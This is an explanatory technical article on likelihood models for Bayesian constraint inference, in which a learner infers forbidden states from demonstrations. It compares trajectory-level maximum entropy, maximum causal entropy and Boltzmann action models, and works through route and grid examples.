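# Demonstrator likelihood models in Bayesian constraint inference

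## What is inferred, and what a likelihood does

Bayesian constraint inference uses a record of an agent's behavior to infer what the agent must not do. The agent, called the demonstrator, can be a person, a robot or a program. The learner, usually a computer program, is given the record and the aim of the demonstrator's task. It assigns a probability to each set of states or actions that the demonstrator might have been avoiding.

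Constraint inference is useful because people leave many of their rules unsaid. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who asks a household robot to make toast or clean the dishes. That person also wants the robot not to break the plates, but would hardly think of mentioning this to a human helper. Engineers can try to write such rules down one by one, but many are easy to forget and hard to express mathematically. The alternative is for the robot to learn them by watching people who already follow them. This approach is called inverse constrained reinforcement learning or inverse constraint learning. It descends from inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner infers the reward an agent is pursuing. In constraint inference, the learner usually takes the reward as given and infers the prohibitions.

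### The setting

Most of this work describes the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In a grid world, a common test bed, the states are cells and the actions are moves to neighbouring cells.

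A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions an agent passes through. Its total reward is the sum of the rewards at each step, sometimes with later rewards weighted less. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A demonstration is all or part of a recorded trajectory from an agent acting under constraints the learner does not know. D stands for the set of all demonstrations.

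A constraint set, C, contains everything that is forbidden under one hypothesis. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a set of state-action pairs and distinguish bans on a state, on an action, and on a feature, which is a property of a step that the model tracks. In their driving example, a generic model might include speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s², but the law on one road prohibits speeds above 100 km/h, and one car's engine cannot manage more than 4 m/s². The legal limit and the physical limit look the same to the learner, because no recording of that car on that road will exceed either. A feasible trajectory is one that is possible in the environment and contains nothing in C.

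The nominal reward is the reward the learner assumes the demonstrator is pursuing. The learner fixes it before inferring any constraint. It can be a generic goal, such as reaching the destination quickly, or it can be learned from earlier observation. For example, Scobee and Sastry learned a reward from recordings of people walking across an empty floor, then used later walks to detect an obstacle on the floor.

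Assuming that the reward is known is a strong assumption. Researchers make it because many combinations of reward and constraint can account for the same behaviour, so they hold one fixed to recover the other (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*). The survey also makes a case for keeping bans separate from rewards. Suppose the shortest path crosses a state s and earns 10, a detour earns 9, and the demonstrator always takes the detour. A ban on s would account for this, and so would an extra loss of 1.5 for entering s. Now move the agent to an environment where the detour earns only 8. Under the ban it still takes the detour, but under the extra loss the short path is worth 8.5, so the agent crosses s, which matters if s is a place where people get hurt.

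### Three routes

In a simple example, an agent must get from a start to a goal by one of three routes. Each route passes through one cell of its own, x, y or z, and only these three cells could be off limits. The total nominal reward is −4 for the route through x, −5 for the route through y and −8 for the route through z. The rewards are negative because they penalize something such as time or distance, so x is the best route, y is slightly worse and z is much worse. The demonstrator takes y every time.

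Before watching anything, the learner gives each cell a probability of 0.1 of being off limits, independently of the other two. Three cells make eight possible constraint sets. If constraints are absolute and the demonstrator never breaks them, a single trip through y eliminates the four sets that contain y. These remain:

| Constraint set | Prior probability | Routes left open |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.729 | x, y, z |
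| x | 0.081 | y, z |
| z | 0.081 | x, y |
| x and z | 0.009 | y |

All four possibilities are logically compatible with what the demonstrator did. Most people who were told that the agent keeps passing up the most efficient route would suspect x and have no particular opinion about z. They would base that suspicion on both the recording and an idea of how people choose routes.

### What demonstrations leave open

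Demonstrations of this kind contain only permitted behaviour, and they look the same whether a missing state is off limits, unattractive or overlooked by the demonstrator. For example, a sensible agent would skip z even if it were permitted, and the demonstrator may not have been told that there was a path through x.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, study this problem in robots that carry an object together, where one robot has a hidden fault such as a joint that cannot move at full speed. If that robot never makes a certain movement, the movement may be impossible for it or merely unnecessary for the task. Its partner may also mask the fault by compensating for it, which keeps the object on the intended path. Ye, Zhang and colleagues therefore model how both robots choose their actions and use the partner's adjustments as evidence about the fault. They state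 that they need such a model because arbitrary behaviour carries no information about what a robot can do.

Scobee and Sastry note that if a learner may choose any constraint set, the one that best fits the demonstrations bans everything the demonstrator did not do. Kim and colleagues see the same tendency in earlier methods and object that such a constraint transfers badly to new tasks, since it rules out harmless behaviour as well as dangerous behaviour. They use demonstrations of several tasks in the same environment to cover more of the harmless states. This helps, but it may still be impossible to tell apart two constraints that differ only on states no demonstrator visits.

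A model of the demonstrator lets the learner treat unvisited states differently from one another. The simplest model is a perfect optimiser. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, reason that if the demonstrator took the lowest-cost permitted trajectory, then every lower-cost trajectory must break some constraint the learner has not been told about. Their program generates such trajectories and looks for an unsafe set that all of them enter and no demonstration enters. Where a lower-cost trajectory crosses several unvisited cells, the learner knows only that at least one of them is unsafe. In the three-route example, the route through x has a lower cost than the demonstrated route and x is its only suspect cell, so x must be unsafe. The route through z has a higher cost, so the learner cannot infer from this argument whether z is safe.

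Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) use the same idea in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. Their method first learns from the demonstrations how the system moves, then computes nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward. It treats that behaviour as evidence of where the constraint lies, so no robot has to try out the dangerous behaviour.

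However, a difference of one unit of reward is little basis for certainty about x. Real demonstrators have habits and make mistakes. If this demonstrator picks routes without regard to reward, avoiding x is no more suspicious than avoiding z. If the demonstrator usually but not always prefers the better route, x deserves more suspicion than z, and how much more depends on the strength of that preference. The recording is the same in both cases, so the conclusions differ only because of what we assume about the demonstrator.

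The assumption also explains why some real constraints go undetected. In a grid world built by Scobee and Sastry, agents had to travel from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, and one true constraint banned moving diagonally up and to the left. Their method did not find this constraint, even with 100 demonstrations. Hardly any agent on that journey would want to make the move anyway, so its absence was little evidence of a ban. A learner could reasonably stay uncertain about whether the move is allowed, but it would be a mistake to conclude that it is allowed because no constraint was found.

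Even with a good model of choice, it can be unclear whether a demonstrator avoids a state because it is banned or because it leads unavoidably to a banned one. A careful driver, for example, avoids both hitting a tree and getting too close to it to stop. Scobee and Sastry account for this in their definition for deterministic environments by also banning any action that leads to a state with no permitted actions, and repeating until there is nothing more to ban. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that constraint learning in general recovers the set of states from which failure can no longer be avoided, rather than the failures themselves. This set depends on how the vehicle moves, so a constraint learned from one car may be too strict for another with better brakes.

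### Bayes' rule for constraints

The learner combines its assumptions with the demonstrations by Bayes' rule:

P(C | D) ∝ P(D | C) P(C)

P(C) is the prior, the probability of a constraint set before the learner has seen any demonstration. P(D | C) is the likelihood, the probability of the demonstrations if C were the true constraint set. P(C | D) is the posterior, the probability of C after the learner has seen the demonstrations. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get the posterior, the learner multiplies prior by likelihood for every candidate, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add to one. Ye and colleagues do this in logarithms. For each of 2,665 candidate limits on the directions in which a robot can push, they add a score for the observed behaviour to the log of the prior.

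The model of the demonstrator enters through the likelihood, which gives the probability of every possible trajectory under a given constraint set. These probabilities add to one. If the constraint set rules out a route that the demonstrator would often have taken, that route's probability is divided among the remaining routes, and the recorded one normally gets a share. Ruling out a tempting route that the demonstrator didn't take therefore makes the recorded one more probable, while ruling out a route with little appeal has almost no effect. The learner's choice of likelihood determines how tempting each route is and how its probability is divided among the others.

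Comparing two hypotheses directly is often easier. The Bayes factor is the likelihood under one divided by the likelihood under the other, and it multiplies the prior odds. In the three-route example, the prior odds that x is off limits are 1 to 9. A Bayes factor of 9 in favour of the ban makes the odds even, a factor of 81 raises the probability of a ban to 0.9, and a factor of 1 leaves it at 0.1. A low posterior probability of a ban can therefore reflect either evidence that the state is safe or a low prior that the demonstrations did not change.

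The hypothesis "x is off limits" covers more than one constraint set, because z may or may not be off limits too. Its likelihood is therefore the average of the likelihoods of those sets, weighted by their prior probabilities. If the demonstrations are independent given the constraints, their likelihoods multiply. A single demonstration with a Bayes factor of 1.5 between two constraint sets is weak evidence, but ten identical demonstrations give a factor of about 58. Errors in the demonstrator model compound in the same way, so more data can make a learner more confident in a false conclusion.

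### From one answer to a distribution

Scobee and Sastry (2019 preprint, ICLR 2020) brought likelihoods of this kind to constraint inference. Chou and colleagues could identify which unsafe sets were consistent with the demonstrations, but had no principled way to rank them. Scobee and Sastry ranked candidate constraint sets by how probable each made the demonstrations. They gave every candidate the same prior probability, so the posterior was proportional to the likelihood, and searched for the single set with the highest likelihood.

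Giving every combination of cells the same prior probability means each cell has a one-half chance of being off limits, so nothing stops the learner from banning any cell it has not seen visited. Scobee and Sastry dealt with this by adding one elementary constraint at a time and stopping when the next addition improved the fit too little. In the three-route example, the prior of 0.1 discourages such bans instead.

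A single best set that contains x also doesn't show whether the evidence overwhelmingly favored banning x or only slightly favored it. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore inferred a posterior distribution over constraints. A learner can use this posterior to request more demonstrations where uncertainty is greatest, or to plan a route that stays acceptable under several plausible constraint sets. Their method also accepts partial trajectories and even disconnected state-action pairs as evidence, because it scores the demonstrator's actions one at a time, whereas Scobee and Sastry had assigned a probability to each trajectory as a whole.

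## Maximum entropy over whole allowed trajectories

Under a constraint set C, Scobee and Sastry give a complete trajectory ξ the probability

P(ξ | C) = exp(βR(ξ)) · 1[ξ is feasible under C] / Z(C)

In the trajectory-level maximum-entropy likelihood, R(ξ) is the trajectory's total nominal reward, and 1[...] equals 1 if the trajectory is feasible and 0 otherwise. β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 all feasible trajectories are equally probable, and as β grows the feasible trajectory with the highest reward has almost all of the probability. The partition function Z(C) is the sum of exp(βR) over every trajectory feasible under C, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add to one.

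If two trajectories are both feasible, the ratio of their probabilities is exp(β(R₁ − R₂)). With β = 1, one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable. C does not appear in this ratio, so a ban rules out some trajectories and raises the probabilities of all the others by the same factor. The formula is exact only when each action has only one possible outcome, so Liu and colleagues list it under deterministic environments.

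### Where the formula comes from

The formula without constraints comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. To learn a reward from demonstrations, they required their model to reproduce the demonstrators' average behaviour, such as the miles they drove on each type of road. Many probability distributions over routes do this. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, because any other would favour some routes over others without support from the data. The physicist Edwin Jaynes had proposed this principle half a century earlier.

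Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, work through the calculation with a constraint set included. When the reward is already known, it is short. We want the P that maximises the entropy, −Σ P(ξ) log P(ξ), under three conditions: the probabilities add to one, the average reward equals some given level, and infeasible trajectories have probability zero. Attach a multiplier λ to the first condition and β to the second, then set the derivative with respect to P(ξ) to zero:

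−log P(ξ) − 1 + λ + βR(ξ) = 0

This gives P(ξ) = exp(λ − 1) · exp(βR(ξ)) for each feasible trajectory. Since the probabilities must add to one, exp(λ − 1) equals 1/Z(C), which gives the formula above. β also reflects the average reward we require, with a higher required average giving a larger β.

The derivation doesn't show that people actually choose this way. Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. On trips held back for testing, the model's most probable route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route. This is encouraging, but the most probable route is the one with the highest reward, so the comparison mostly tests the learned reward. Constraint inference also needs roughly correct probabilities for the less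 attractive routes.

### How much N demonstrations count

Suppose that N independent demonstrations all respect C. Multiplying their probabilities gives

P(D | C) = exp(β × total reward of the N demonstrations) / Z(C)^N

If there were no constraint, the numerator would be the same and the denominator would be Z(∅)^N, where ∅ is the empty set. Dividing one expression by the other cancels the rewards:

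P(D | C) / P(D | ∅) = (Z(∅) / Z(C))^N

Z(∅) adds up exp(βR) over all trajectories, and Z(C) adds it up over only those that avoid C. So Z(C)/Z(∅) is the probability that an agent with no constraint would have avoided C anyway, an identity that Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces*, state as a theorem. Write p_C for the probability that an unconstrained agent would have violated C. Then Z(C)/Z(∅) = 1 − p_C, and the Bayes factor in favour of C over no constraint is

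1 / (1 − p_C)^N

If an unconstrained agent would violate C half the time, each demonstration that respects C doubles the odds that C is a constraint. If the agent would violate C only 1% of the time, each such demonstration raises the odds by about 1%. In either case, a single demonstration that violates C rules it out.

The reward the demonstrator earns does not affect how much the demonstrations raise the odds of a ban they never violate. In the three-route example, a demonstrator who always takes z gives up four units of reward compared with x, and one who always takes y gives up only one, but both raise the odds of a ban on x alone by the same factor. Always taking z matters because it also leaves y unvisited, so a ban on both x and y becomes a candidate, and that ban has a much larger p_C. The learner needs to know only how many demonstrations there are and which candidates they touch.

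Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, use this result to calculate how confident a learner should be in a single suspected constraint:

P(C | D) = P(C) / (P(C) + (1 − p_C)^N (1 − P(C)))

(Their printed version has a minus sign in the denominator where Bayes' rule requires a plus.) The formula assumes that C is the only possible constraint. Stocking and colleagues note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable if any combination of candidates can hold.

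They also interpret the randomness in the model as the learner's uncertainty about the demonstrator's reward, rather than as carelessness by the demonstrator. This interpretation raises a problem for the Nth power. Suppose a driver has always disliked a certain road, and the nominal reward doesn't include this. The driver will avoid the road on ten trips for the same reason, so the formula counts the trips as ten observations when they are closer to one.

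### The three routes at β = 1

The rewards of the three routes were −4, −5 and −8. With β = 1, their exponentials are 0.01832, 0.00674 and 0.00034, which add up to Z(∅) = 0.02539. An unconstrained agent therefore takes x with probability 0.721, y with probability 0.265 and z with probability 0.013.

One trip through y multiplies the odds of a ban on x, against no ban at all, by 1/(1 − 0.721) = 3.59. Five trips multiply them by about 596. For z, one trip gives a factor of 1.013 and five trips give only 1.07. Combining these likelihoods with the earlier prior of 0.1 per cell gives the following posterior (the first column already leaves out the sets that contain y):

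| Constraint set | Prior, with y known to be open | After one trip | After five trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.810 | 0.642 | 0.013 |
| x | 0.090 | 0.256 | 0.863 |
| z | 0.090 | 0.072 | 0.002 |
| x and z | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.122 |

The total probability that x is off limits rises from 0.10 to 0.29 after one trip and to 0.985 after five. One detour is weak evidence because an unconstrained agent would take y about a quarter of the time.

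The probability for z rises from 0.10 to 0.12, which is more than a factor of 1.07 would produce. By the fifth trip the learner is nearly sure that x is closed. An agent that can't use x has to choose between y and z, and would choose z on 4.7% of trips instead of 1.3%. Five trips without z then give a factor of about 1.27. The strength of the evidence from avoiding one state therefore depends on which other states are off limits, so p_C has to be recalculated whenever the assumed constraints change.

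### Why the best fit bans everything unvisited

Suppose a constraint set C is consistent with the demonstrations, and the learner considers adding to it a state that no demonstration visits. The demonstrations remain feasible and their rewards stay the same, so the numerator of the likelihood does not change. The partition function Z loses the terms for trajectories that pass through the new state. Those terms are all positive, so Z falls and the likelihood rises, unless no feasible trajectory passed through that state, in which case both stay the same.

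The same argument applies to every other unvisited state, so banning all of them gives a likelihood at least as high as any other constraint set. In the three-route example, each trip has a probability of 0.953 if only x is banned and 1 if z is banned too. More demonstrations do not reverse this ranking unless they visit z. A learner that only maximises the likelihood will therefore ban z, although the demonstrations give almost no evidence that z is forbidden.

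One remedy is to restrict the hypotheses. Scobee and Sastry suggest a library of plausible constraints for the system, such as the unsafe sets that engineers can calculate from how a vehicle moves. Stocking and colleagues' 2021 and 2022 methods divide the space into regions and look for one forbidden region at a time. Even then, a large region has an advantage over a small one, because more trajectories pass through it and p_C is higher. Stocking and colleagues therefore recommend candidate regions of equal size.

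A learner can also subtract a penalty for each additional ban. Scobee and Sastry considered this but pointed out that the number of combinations to compare grows exponentially with the number of states, actions and features. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, avoid listing combinations by training a neural network that gives each state-action pair a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means allowed. They use the same likelihood and add a penalty that pushes the scores towards 1. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares four methods on grids and finds that the learned constraint set is usually larger than the true one, even in methods that penalise size, which suggests that such penalties have only a limited effect. Most of the methods still learned to behave much like the expert, because banning a state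 that nobody wants to visit hardly changes behaviour. Imitating the expert well is therefore poor evidence that the constraints are right.

A prior has the same effect as a penalty on the number of banned cells. If each cell has a prior probability of 0.1 of being banned, each extra ban divides the prior probability of the set by 9, so it improves the posterior only if it raises the likelihood more than ninefold. This takes two trips for x and, once x is banned, 46 for z. Under this model, a long enough record without z should lead to a ban on z, because an agent free to use z would take it about once in 21 trips.

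### Scobee and Sastry's greedy search

Scobee and Sastry used a stopping rule instead. Their program starts with no constraints and a list of elementary candidates, each of which bans one state, one action or one feature. It then repeats these steps:

1. Calculate what share of trajectories would touch each candidate at least once, given the bans adopted so far.
2. Set aside every candidate that a demonstration touches.
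3. Pick the remaining candidate with the largest share, since banning it raises the likelihood most.
4. Add it to the constraint set if it improves the fit by more than a threshold. Otherwise stop.

For the first step, Scobee and Sastry adapted an algorithm by Ziebart and colleagues that works backwards from the end of the task to find the probability of each action, then forwards to find how often each state is visited. They needed to count trajectories rather than visits, because a trajectory that enters a forbidden cell three times is still only one infeasible trajectory.

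Adding the best candidate at each step does not always produce the best combination. But finding the best combination is a version of the standard maximum coverage problem, for which the greedy method has a known guarantee. A greedy set of two bans removes at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair, and a greedy set of any size removes more than 63% as much as the best set of that size. The guarantee covers only how well the set fits the demonstrations, and a set that fits well can still contain false bans.

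The stopping rule uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over trajectories is from the frequencies in the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry chose it over the raw probability of the demonstrations, which changes with their number even if each one is equally typical. A new ban reduces the KL divergence by the average gain in log-likelihood per demonstration, which is log(1/(1 − p)), where p is the share from step 1. They set the threshold for this reduction at 0.1, so the program accepts a ban only if p is above 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 9.5%.

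This condition does not depend on N. In the three-route example, the program bans x immediately, with p = 0.721. It then computes p = 0.047 for z and stops, regardless of the number of trips. With the prior of 0.1, z would have entered the best set at trip 46. The fixed threshold does not account for the evidence that builds up over a long record, but it also keeps small errors in the demonstrator model from building up into a ban.

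### Tests on a grid and on people

Scobee and Sastry first tested the program on the 9-by-9 grid world described earlier, whose nominal reward favours short routes. Some cells produced a "green" or "blue" feature. The true constraints included states, actions and a feature. From 100 demonstrations, the program banned a feature, then an action, then four states, and all six bans matched the true constraints. It missed the ban on a diagonal move, which could not pass the threshold because too few trajectories include that move.

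They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging over ten sets of demonstrations at each setting. The false positive rate, here the share of the program's bans that were not true constraints, was higher with lower thresholds and fell with more demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the KL divergence could be very small even when many of the bans were false.

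The formula for p accounts for both trends. If a permitted state lies on 10% of trajectories, a single demonstration misses it with probability 0.9, and the program may then ban it because 10% is above the threshold. With 100 independent demonstrations, the probability that all of them miss it is about 0.00003. More demonstrations reduce false bans by visiting permitted states and removing them from the list. Lowering the threshold increases false bans because it puts rarely visited states at risk, and a small set of demonstrations is most likely to miss those states.

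In this test, Scobee and Sastry generated the demonstrations from the same model that the program used to interpret them. The test therefore shows how well the search works when the likelihood is correct.

In the second test, sixteen volunteers walked around an obstacle, and the program received their paths on a grid of one-foot cells. It banned only some of the obstacle's cells, but its bans made visits to the others unlikely too. It also banned three empty cells by mistake. A lower threshold would have banned more of the obstacle's cells but risked more such errors.

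In his dissertation, *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee (2020) looks more closely at these three cells. He compares the paths the model predicts under the true obstacle with those it predicts under the learned bans. The learned bans fit the walkers better because they shift more of the predicted paths to the left of the obstacle. Scobee concludes that the program was maximising the likelihood as intended, and that some bias outside the model may have influenced how people walked. If the volunteers simply preferred to pass on the left, the model could represent this only by banning cells elsewhere, and adding more volunteers with the same habit would not have corrected the mistake.

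Shah and colleagues still use this likelihood and a greedy search in 2026, but they learn the rewards together with the constraints and allow for demonstrators who want different things. In one test, ten trajectories came from an agent that liked grass and ten from an agent that liked rocks, and neither could enter water. The program banned the water cells and several permitted cells that neither agent had visited. Over 50 runs with a threshold of 0.05, it found 95.5% of the forbidden states on average, and about 13% of the states it banned were permitted. Shah and colleagues call the threshold arguably the most critical setting. The program misses real constraints if the threshold is too high and bans cells that the demonstrators merely disliked if it is too low. They also find that banning an unvisited state on the best paths greatly increases the likelihood, while banning one at the edge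 of the grid barely changes it.

### Continuous states

A computer can calculate p_C exactly on a grid by adding up probabilities cell by cell. A car or a human body has positions, angles and speeds that vary continuously, and the number of cells needed grows exponentially with the number of these variables. In 2021, Stocking and colleagues tried a grid approximation on a simulated pendulum with 100 candidate regions of angle and speed. After nine demonstrations, the true constraint was usually among the five most probable candidates, although the approximation worked less well where the pendulum was unstable.

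Their 2022 method estimates p_C by sampling instead. It first trains a policy by reinforcement learning, with an objective that rewards both task success and randomness in the choice of actions, so that the policy approximates the unconstrained maximum-entropy distribution. It then runs this policy many times and, for each candidate region, estimates p_C as the fraction of simulated trajectories that enter the region.

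By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that an estimate from n trajectories is off by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²n). With 1,000 trajectories, an error of more than 0.05 has a probability of at most 1.4%. This bound covers only sampling error, not error in the trained policy. It is also more useful for ranking candidates than for calculating a posterior, because a small error in p_C can change the Bayes factor a lot. When p_C is 0.98, the Bayes factor for one demonstration is 50, but an estimate of 0.99 would make it 100.

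Sampling works poorly when demonstrators are close to optimal, because nearly all the simulated trajectories then fall close to the best path and give little information about other paths. Stocking and colleagues propose sampling with a lower β and reweighting the trajectories to correct for the difference in β.

The learner can train the policy and estimate p_C for every region before it sees a demonstration. When a demonstration arrives, the learner only has to rule out the regions that the demonstrator entered and select the remaining region with the highest p_C, so it can infer a constraint while watching someone move.

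Stocking and colleagues compared sampling with the grid approximation on the pendulum, using demonstrations from a separate optimal-control program rather than from their own model. The two methods did about equally well for a constraint near the pendulum's stable position, but sampling did better for one in the unstable part of its motion.

Stocking and colleagues also tried the method on a one-tenth-scale model car that a person steered by remote control. The driver's task was to stay in the right-hand lane and reach the end of the road quickly, but a marked area blocked part of that lane. They divided the two lanes into 28 candidate regions and sampled 1,000 trajectories from a policy that had learned to drive the clear road. They chose β and the reward to match how the person drove without an obstacle. They then collected seven demonstrations and analysed each separately.

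In three cases the method picked the region that best matched the obstacle. In the other four it picked a neighbouring region, because the driver had turned slightly earlier than necessary. The nominal reward included no benefit for leaving a safety margin, so the method treated the road left unused by the early turn as a possible constraint. All seven regions were close to the obstacle, and each was inferred from a single demonstration. The swerve was very informative because an unobstructed driver would almost certainly have stayed in the lane.

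## Softmax models of one action at a time

The trajectory-level likelihood needs complete recordings, from start to finish, and is exact only where each action has a single possible outcome. Real recordings often meet neither condition. A traffic camera films a car for a few seconds in the middle of its journey, and a robot on a wet floor does not always end up where it steers. A learner can handle both problems by modelling one choice at a time. It calculates the probability that the demonstrator would choose each recorded action over the others available in the same state, then multiplies these probabilities together.

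The learner needs a value for each action, and that value depends on what the demonstrator will do afterwards. The Boltzmann action likelihood assumes that the demonstrator will choose perfectly from then on, while maximum causal entropy assumes that later choices will be as noisy as the present one. This difference can determine whether a demonstration counts as evidence for or against a ban.

### The Boltzmann action likelihood

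Let Q*_C(s, a) be the expected total reward of an agent that takes action a in state s and then acts optimally without breaking C. The Boltzmann action likelihood is

P(D | C) = ∏ exp(βQ*_C(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*_C(s, b))

The product runs over all recorded state-action pairs, and the sum runs over the actions b that C allows in s. A recorded action that C bans has probability zero. The fraction is a softmax, a function that turns values into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

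For each candidate constraint set, the learner removes the banned actions, computes the optimal values of the remaining ones, and applies the softmax in every state where it has seen the demonstrator act. A ban can change the probability of an action taken many steps earlier, because it changes what that action could lead to.

The formula comes from reward learning. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) wanted a posterior over the rewards an expert might be pursuing. They reasoned that an expert is more likely to choose an action the higher its optimal value, and that this tendency is stronger the more confidence we have in the expert. They chose an exponential form because it has these properties and is easy to work with, rather than deriving it from a principle such as maximum entropy. They also assumed that the expert is trying to maximise total reward,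 rather than exploring, and that the expert's policy stays the same over time. Because the policy is fixed, the learner can multiply the probabilities of separate choices.

Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states. One demonstrator was a learning program that they stopped shortly before it reached the optimal policy, and another planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither chose actions by the softmax formula. The method was still substantially better at recovering the rewards and a good policy than an earlier algorithm that looked for a single best reward. This suggests that the method can work despite some mismatch between the likelihood and the demonstrator, at least for learning rewards.

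They left the denominator unspecified and treated it as a constant in a proof about their sampling algorithm. A learner that infers constraints can't do this, because all the evidence in favour of a ban comes from the denominator. Adding a ban never raises the optimal value of an action, so the numerator either falls or stays the same. The likelihood can therefore rise only if the denominator shrinks, which happens when the ban removes or devalues an attractive alternative.

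In the three-route example, the demonstrator chooses once between x, y and z. The optimal value of each action is then the total reward of its route, so the Boltzmann action likelihood gives the same probabilities as the trajectory-level model. The two models can differ only when the demonstrator makes several choices in a row or when outcomes are random.

### Maximum causal entropy

The trajectory-level model spreads probability as evenly as possible over whole trajectories. In a random environment, a trajectory contains both the agent's choices and the environment's accidents. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the entropy of a trajectory into these two parts:

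entropy of the trajectory = entropy of the transitions + causal entropy

The causal entropy measures how uncertain the agent's action is given the current state, summed over all time steps. The transition entropy measures how uncertain the next state is after the agent acts. A model that maximises the sum of the two favours some actions just because their results are unpredictable. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the transition entropy a bonus and warns that it can produce policies that head for the most random areas.

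Maximum causal entropy leaves the bonus out. Each choice depends only on what the environment has revealed so far, and the model makes these choices as random as it can while still reaching the required level of reward. This leads to three equations:

Q_C(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V_C(s′)]

V_C(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(βQ_C(s, a))

P(a | s, C) = exp(β(Q_C(s, a) − V_C(s)))

Here r(s, a) is the reward for one step, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over the possible next states. The sum includes only the actions that C allows. The learner starts at the final step, which has no future rewards, and works backwards. If later rewards count for less, it multiplies E[V_C(s′)] by a discount factor.

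These equations are the standard ones for computing an optimal policy, with a "soft" maximum in place of the ordinary one. If a state has two actions worth −2 and −6, its soft value at β = 1 is −1.98, slightly above the value of the better action. If both are worth −2, its soft value is −1.31. Having several good actions therefore raises a state's soft value, which exceeds the value of the best action by at most log(n)/β when there are n actions.

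When each action has a single outcome, this model gives the same answer as the trajectory-level one. Each step of a demonstration has probability exp(β(r(s, a) + V_C(s′) − V_C(s))). Multiplying these probabilities along a complete trajectory cancels the soft value of every intermediate state, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The result is exp(βR)/exp(βV_C(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state, which is the trajectory-level formula with Z(C) = exp(βV_C(s₀)). Gleave and Toyer prove this equivalence for a fixed starting state.

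Maximum causal entropy therefore extends the trajectory-level model to random environments. The Boltzmann action likelihood differs from the trajectory-level model even on a deterministic grid.

### Why fragments are enough

Both likelihoods are products with one term for each recorded choice. To calculate a term, the learner needs the state, the action and the values of the actions available in that state. It doesn't need to know how the demonstrator reached the state or what happened afterwards. The learner can therefore use a few seconds from the middle of a journey, or unconnected state-action pairs from different days.

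The trajectory-level formula compares complete trajectories by their total reward. To apply it directly to a fragment, the learner would have to sum over every possible beginning and ending. In a deterministic environment, the learner can avoid this by using the soft values, which summarise all the possible endings. The probability of each action then depends on the past only through the current state.

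This freedom has two limits. If the task has a deadline, the soft values depend on the time remaining, so the learner needs the time of each action. The product also takes the recorded states as given. If a camera covers an entire floor and never records anyone in one corner, that absence may be informative, but a likelihood for separate actions uses only the choices people made where the camera recorded them.

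### Three comparisons

In each of these situations, a demonstrator passes up something attractive, and a learner considers whether it was banned. The table gives the Bayes factor in favour of the ban from one demonstration, with β = 1.

| Situation | Trajectory-level | Maximum causal entropy | Boltzmann action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding an action that opens ten paths | 11 | 11 | 2 |
| Avoiding a bad gamble | 4.7 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
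| Turning away from a shortcut at the last moment | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.62 |

A demonstrator chooses between an action that leads to a single path and one that leads to a state with ten paths. All eleven paths earn the same reward. The demonstrator takes the first action, and the learner considers whether the state with ten paths is forbidden.

The trajectory-level model gives each path a probability of 1/11, so the ban raises the probability of the demonstration from 1/11 to 1. The Boltzmann action model gives each of the two actions a probability of one half because their optimal values are equal, so the ban only doubles the probability of the demonstration. If the ban has a prior probability of 0.1, a single demonstration raises it to 0.55 under the trajectory-level model and to 0.18 under the Boltzmann action model. Changing β doesn't reduce this difference, because all the rewards are equal.

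The factor of 11 makes sense if the ten paths are distinct options, such as ten shops a customer could visit, but less sense if they are distinct only because of how the learner drew the map. On a grid, someone crossing an open floor to a point five cells to the right and five cells up can choose among 252 shortest paths. If the learner halves the width of the cells, there are 184,756. Suppose the alternative is a corridor of the same length with only one path. Under the trajectory-level model, seeing someone take the corridor favours a ban on the open floor by a factor of 253, or 184,757 on the finer grid, although the person and the building are the same. The Boltzmann action model gives a factor of 2 for this first choice on both grids.

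However, the Boltzmann action model depends on how the learner divides a task into actions. If the demonstrator stood in front of eleven doors, each leading to one of the paths, the model would give each door a probability of 1/11. Banning ten doors would multiply the probability of the remaining door by 11, as in the trajectory-level model. The factor falls to 2 only when the ten banned doors are in a room behind a single door, so that the demonstrator first chooses between two doors.

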